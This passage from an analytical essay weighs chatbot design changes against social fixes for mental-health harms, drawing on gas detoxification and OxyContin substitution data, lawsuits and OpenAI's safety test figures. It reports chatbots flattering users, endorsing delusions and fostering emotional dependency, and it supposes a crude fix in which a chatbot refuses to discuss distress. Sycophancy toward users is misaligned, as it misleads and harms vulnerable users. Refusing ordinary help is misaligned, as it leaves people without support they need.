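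| Change | Cases prevented if it worked completely for everyone | Share of people reached | Share of the effect removed | Cases actually prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Befriending programme | 80 | 2% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Less sycophantic model | 70 | 100% | 50% | 35 |

The programme would have to reach 44% of isolated users to match the model change. This comparison somewhat understates the programme's benefits, since it would also help isolated people who have never used a chatbot and would probably reduce other illnesses. The cost of each change also matters, but the table leaves it out.

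The two changes also overlap. If the company fixes the model first, the rate among isolated users falls to 65 per million. If the fix also halves the effect on users who aren't isolated, their rate falls from 20 to 15. Ending isolation would then prevent 50 cases instead of 80.

A model change can also do more harm than good if it removes something that was helping. Suppose the chatbot had also been preventing some other crisis in 50 of these million people each year, perhaps by persuading them to see a doctor. The company reduces sycophancy crudely, by making the chatbot refuse to discuss distress, and 40 of the 50 now have the crisis. The change prevents 35 cases but causes 40, so the befriending programme, which prevents 1.6, would have been the better choice.

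Users may also leave. Suppose 30% of them move to an app that adds 210 cases per million instead of 70, for a total rate of 240. The 700,000 who stay will have about 46 cases and the 300,000 who leave will have 72, so the total rises from 100 to about 118. With these figures, the change increases the number of cases if more than 20% of users switch. But if the other app is only as harmful as the old chatbot was, the total can't rise above 100 no matter how many people leave.

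So the size of a cause is a poor guide to what to fix first. The choice also depends on how many people a change would reach, how well it would work, and what those people would do instead. Two public health episodes show how much that last factor can vary.

### When British gas stopped being poisonous

In the early 1960s, the gas British homes used for cooking and heating was poisonous and was involved in a large share of suicides. The supply became non-toxic over the following decade. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clark and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides continued to rise in most other European countries.

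Gas accounted for 40% of the 1963 deaths, or about 2,290, and for almost none by 1975. If nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen to about 3,430. The actual total was about 260 higher, so even if all of those extra deaths were substitutions, other methods replaced only about one in nine gas deaths.

People's lives do not seem to have become easier over this period. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, point out that unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971 while suicide fell, the opposite of the usual pattern. Suicides not involving gas still tracked unemployment closely, with a correlation of 0.88 between 1955 and 1980, though Kreitman and Platt thought the link was complex and mostly indirect. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex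 group as the gas became less toxic, and argued that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced the change.

The British figures are the most encouraging, however. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviews what happened elsewhere. In Scotland, gas had accounted for nearly half of suicides, but the overall rate fell by only 10% between 1962 and 1975 because suicides by other methods increased. The overall rate rose by 31% in the Netherlands, 34% in Belgium, 12% in West Germany, 20% in Japan and 17% in Australia.

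Substitution can't explain those increases. If everyone who would have died from gas had died in another way, the total would have stayed the same, so something else must have raised it. In Belgium, gas had accounted for only about 4% of suicides, so removing it could not have made much difference to the total. Lim and colleagues conclude that restricting a poison is most promising when it is both lethal and common. Because suicide was rising for other reasons in several of these countries, it is hard to tell how many lives the safer gas saved there.

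The British case is good evidence that changing a product can save a person's life even when their despair came from somewhere else, which counts against a common argument that changing chatbots is pointless. It is not evidence that chatbots are involved in anything like 40% of suicides. People dispute the chatbot's role in a death, whereas nobody doubted the role of gas in a gas death. Households also gave up nothing they wanted, since the new gas worked just as well for cooking.

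### When OxyContin became harder to misuse

OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that many Americans misused. In 2010 its maker replaced it with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, which made misuse more difficult but left the drug working normally for patients. Misuse fell by about 40% over the next four years. Deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people over the same period.

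The timing alone could be a coincidence, because states were also restricting opioids in other ways. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compared states. If the new pill had pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. They did, starting the year after the change. Before the change, high-misuse and low-misuse states had looked nearly identical on heroin deaths. Each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse was associated with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000. The result held without Florida, which had cracked down on clinics that overprescribed, and misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise.

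By one estimate, the new pill may explain up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. It had no net effect on total overdose deaths, because the extra heroin deaths roughly cancelled out the deaths it prevented.

Not everyone accepts this account. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the wider evidence as limited and mixed, and mentions research that places the switch to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also saw a slight rise from 2007, but argue that an earlier trend doesn't explain such a sharp break in 2010. The comparison between states seems to me strong evidence that the new pill mattered, though the 80% is an upper figure that depends on extrapolating those differences to the whole country.

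Alpert concluded in an American Economic Association article that disrupting the supply of one drug may not be enough, and that addressing demand through addiction treatment could work better. People make a similar argument about loneliness and companion apps.

The two cases differ mainly in whether people wanted the dangerous feature. Nobody bought gas because it was poisonous, so most people stayed with the safer version. People who misused OxyContin wanted what the new pill lacked, and some looked for it elsewhere.

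Chatbot changes can resemble either case. Most users might not notice a change that stops a model from endorsing delusions but leaves it warm and useful. Removing a companion's affection, or barring a group of users altogether, takes away what those users came for. Removing sycophancy is somewhere in between, as the protests over losing GPT-4o suggest. The comparison with heroin is limited, since most chatbot users are not physically dependent on anything and the app they switch to is not usually deadlier than the one they left. But switching is also much easier, because it takes a minute and is legal.

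### Whether blaming technology hides social causes

*Human Problems*, a Techdirt article by law scholars Kevin Frazier, Brian Frye, Michael Goodyear and Jess Miers, makes the strongest case for looking at surrounding conditions. It argues that treating suicides as technology problems hides the conditions that lead to them. Suicide has no single cause, and risk comes from factors such as trauma, isolation, discrimination and money trouble. Teenagers have lost places to meet as libraries cut their hours and community centres closed, and school counselling is underfunded. On this view, people blame chatbots partly because it is easier than fixing these problems, much as earlier generations blamed comic books and heavy metal.

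They would rather spend the effort on household finances, housing, insurance for mental health care, more clinicians, social connection, and keeping lethal means away from people at risk. They accept that technology companies should consider how to reduce harm, and that a chatbot might pass the but-for test in some cases. They also think AI could help by spotting teenagers in danger.

Much of this is right, but I see three problems with the argument.

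Blaming the conditions around the user can mean treating disputed facts as background. Frazier and his co-authors list Sewell Setzer's withdrawal from teachers and peers and his severe lack of sleep among the signs of risk. Setzer's mother alleges that he became withdrawn only after he started using Character.AI. If so, the app may have helped cause one of the conditions that supposedly explain his death.

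Restricting access to lethal means changes a person's surroundings without addressing the reasons for their despair. Frazier and his co-authors include it among the evidence-based measures, and the British gas case shows how well it can work. Since they accept that measure, they can't consistently reject a change to a chatbot merely because it would treat a symptom.

The article also doesn't give an example of a service that lost money because people were worried about chatbots. The library cuts and closed community centres it describes have other explanations, such as tight budgets and the pandemic. A legislature that spends a session on age checks may well do less about counselling, because its attention is limited. But the engineers who retrain a model would not otherwise be working on after-school programs, so the two kinds of fix compete less than the article suggests.

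Advocates of design liability reply that the product and the conditions around the user aren't separate. Social Media Victims Law Center's *How AI Chatbot Companions Create Emotional Dependency* describes the connection feature by feature. A chatbot that answers at any hour gives a teenager a reason not to wake a parent. Memory makes it seem to know him, and affectionate language makes it seem like a friend who will never reject him. As he relies on it more, he sees less of other people. The firm represents families suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in this account, and its evidence is mostly allegations from its own cases. Randomised studies have so far found smaller effects in ordinary users.

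Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a law requiring chatbot companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. It objects that companies can drop voluntary safeguards that hinder growth, and reports that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

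The advocacy group also concedes that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. It uses this to argue for a law that covers every company, which is a good answer to part of the OxyContin problem. If all the popular apps have to meet the same standard, a user who leaves one is less likely to end up on a worse one. The law would be much less effective against foreign apps or models that people run on their own computers.

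### What companies changed under pressure

Meetali Jain, the lawyer who runs Tech Justice Law, thinks lawsuits change companies where bad publicity doesn't. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* reports that she made this case to parents who were reluctant to sue, citing the safety changes Character.AI made after the Setzer litigation, including its ban on minors. Goldman, the law professor who criticised the Garcia order, told the same reporters that tracing a psychological harm back to a single cause is usually impossible. Both could be right, since a company can fix a fault without knowing how many people it hurt. The effect of the lawsuits is also hard to isolate, because regulators and journalists were pressing the companies at the same time.

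Character.AI also shows that legal pressure can threaten an entire platform. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that the chief executive cited legal costs, investors' worries about litigation and the company's struggle to make a profit. He told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. The company's notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), says the platform will close if no buyer is willing to keep it running. If it closes, some of its roughly 12 million monthly users may spend more time with friends and others may move to a less careful app. It would be useful to find out how many do each.

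OpenAI has published the most about its changes. In October 2025, besides retraining its model, it expanded access to crisis hotlines, added break reminders, and began moving sensitive conversations to safer models. It then tested the updated GPT-5 on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. The first two columns of figures give the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards, as judged by an automated grader. The last column gives the reduction in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians.

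| Type of conversation | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 | Fewer poor replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

These are large improvements, if the tests are fair. The automated scores show larger gains than the clinicians' ratings, but they were measured against a different model, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, which limits the precision of any such figure. OpenAI also wrote the standards, chose the conversations and reported the results.

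OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later change aimed at risks that build up slowly. A separate model writes short, temporary notes about worrying things a user has said, and ChatGPT can consult them in later chats. In tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of safe replies rose by 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

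Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with the notes and without them. That suggests the change is more like the safer gas than the new OxyContin, at least for most people. Someone in the middle of a delusion might be much more likely to notice that the chatbot had stopped agreeing with him.

### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. In August 2026, OpenAI added a teen mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users enter it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates they are under 18.

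The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) is a rare outside test of such a change. The institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, had already been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that ChatGPT refused sexual role play and more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But when clinical reviewers thought a reply should include a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 23% of cases, down from 33% before teen mode launched. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

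If a teenager has a trusted adult, advice to talk to that adult may be better than a hotline number. The advice is less useful to an isolated teenager, who may well have no such adult, as Gallup's survey suggested. A change that helps the average teenager could therefore leave the most isolated ones worse off.

The other protections often failed to start. Testers posing as teenagers on newly linked accounts discussed self-harm for up to an hour without triggering a parental alert. The institute received four alerts, all on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later said that alerts can take several hours to activate on a new account, but Fowler says they also failed well after that. To test age prediction, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week. The prompts strongly hinted that the users were children and eventually said they were 13.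 ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched the accounts to teen mode.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputed the findings. The test had no comparison group, so another change to ChatGPT in the same weeks could explain part of the fall in referrals. The institute also takes money from industry, including from makers of products it evaluates, though it says it has full control over its results. Still, the evidence that age prediction failed doesn't depend on a before-and-after comparison, and the failure is serious because protections for teenagers can't help those the system treats as adults.

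### Visible fixes and slow harms

A company can point to hotline numbers, parental alerts and age checks as safety measures. A reporter can test whether a hotline number appears, and a lawyer can ask why it didn't. It is much harder to hold a company to account when a user sleeps an hour less each night for a year.

Publicly known cases are also skewed toward sudden disasters. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'Social media on steroids'* (2026) reports Jain's estimate that about 250 people have contacted her organisation about harms they attribute to chatbots. They describe suicides and delusions, but also dependency, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. The last three are less likely to end up in court, because a claim needs an injury that a jury can recognise and value. Judging by the articles Hudon reviewed, they are also less likely to make the news.

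OpenAI's priorities partly fit this pattern. It limited its safety notes to acute situations such as suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It makes sense to deal with a suicidal plan first, because it is far more urgent than a slower problem such as emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But by OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, the same share as have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

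Companies have not ignored slow harms, though. OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model, and estimated that its October 2025 update cut poor replies in conversations involving emotional reliance by about 80%. Lawsuits may even have helped, since the California families also complain about memory and flattery.

The weakness of these tests is that they score the model's reply and not what the user does next. If a user writes that he prefers the chatbot to real people, the updated model encourages him to keep up his friendships, and OpenAI can score that reply within seconds. The score would be the same whether he called a friend that evening or kept typing until four in the morning.
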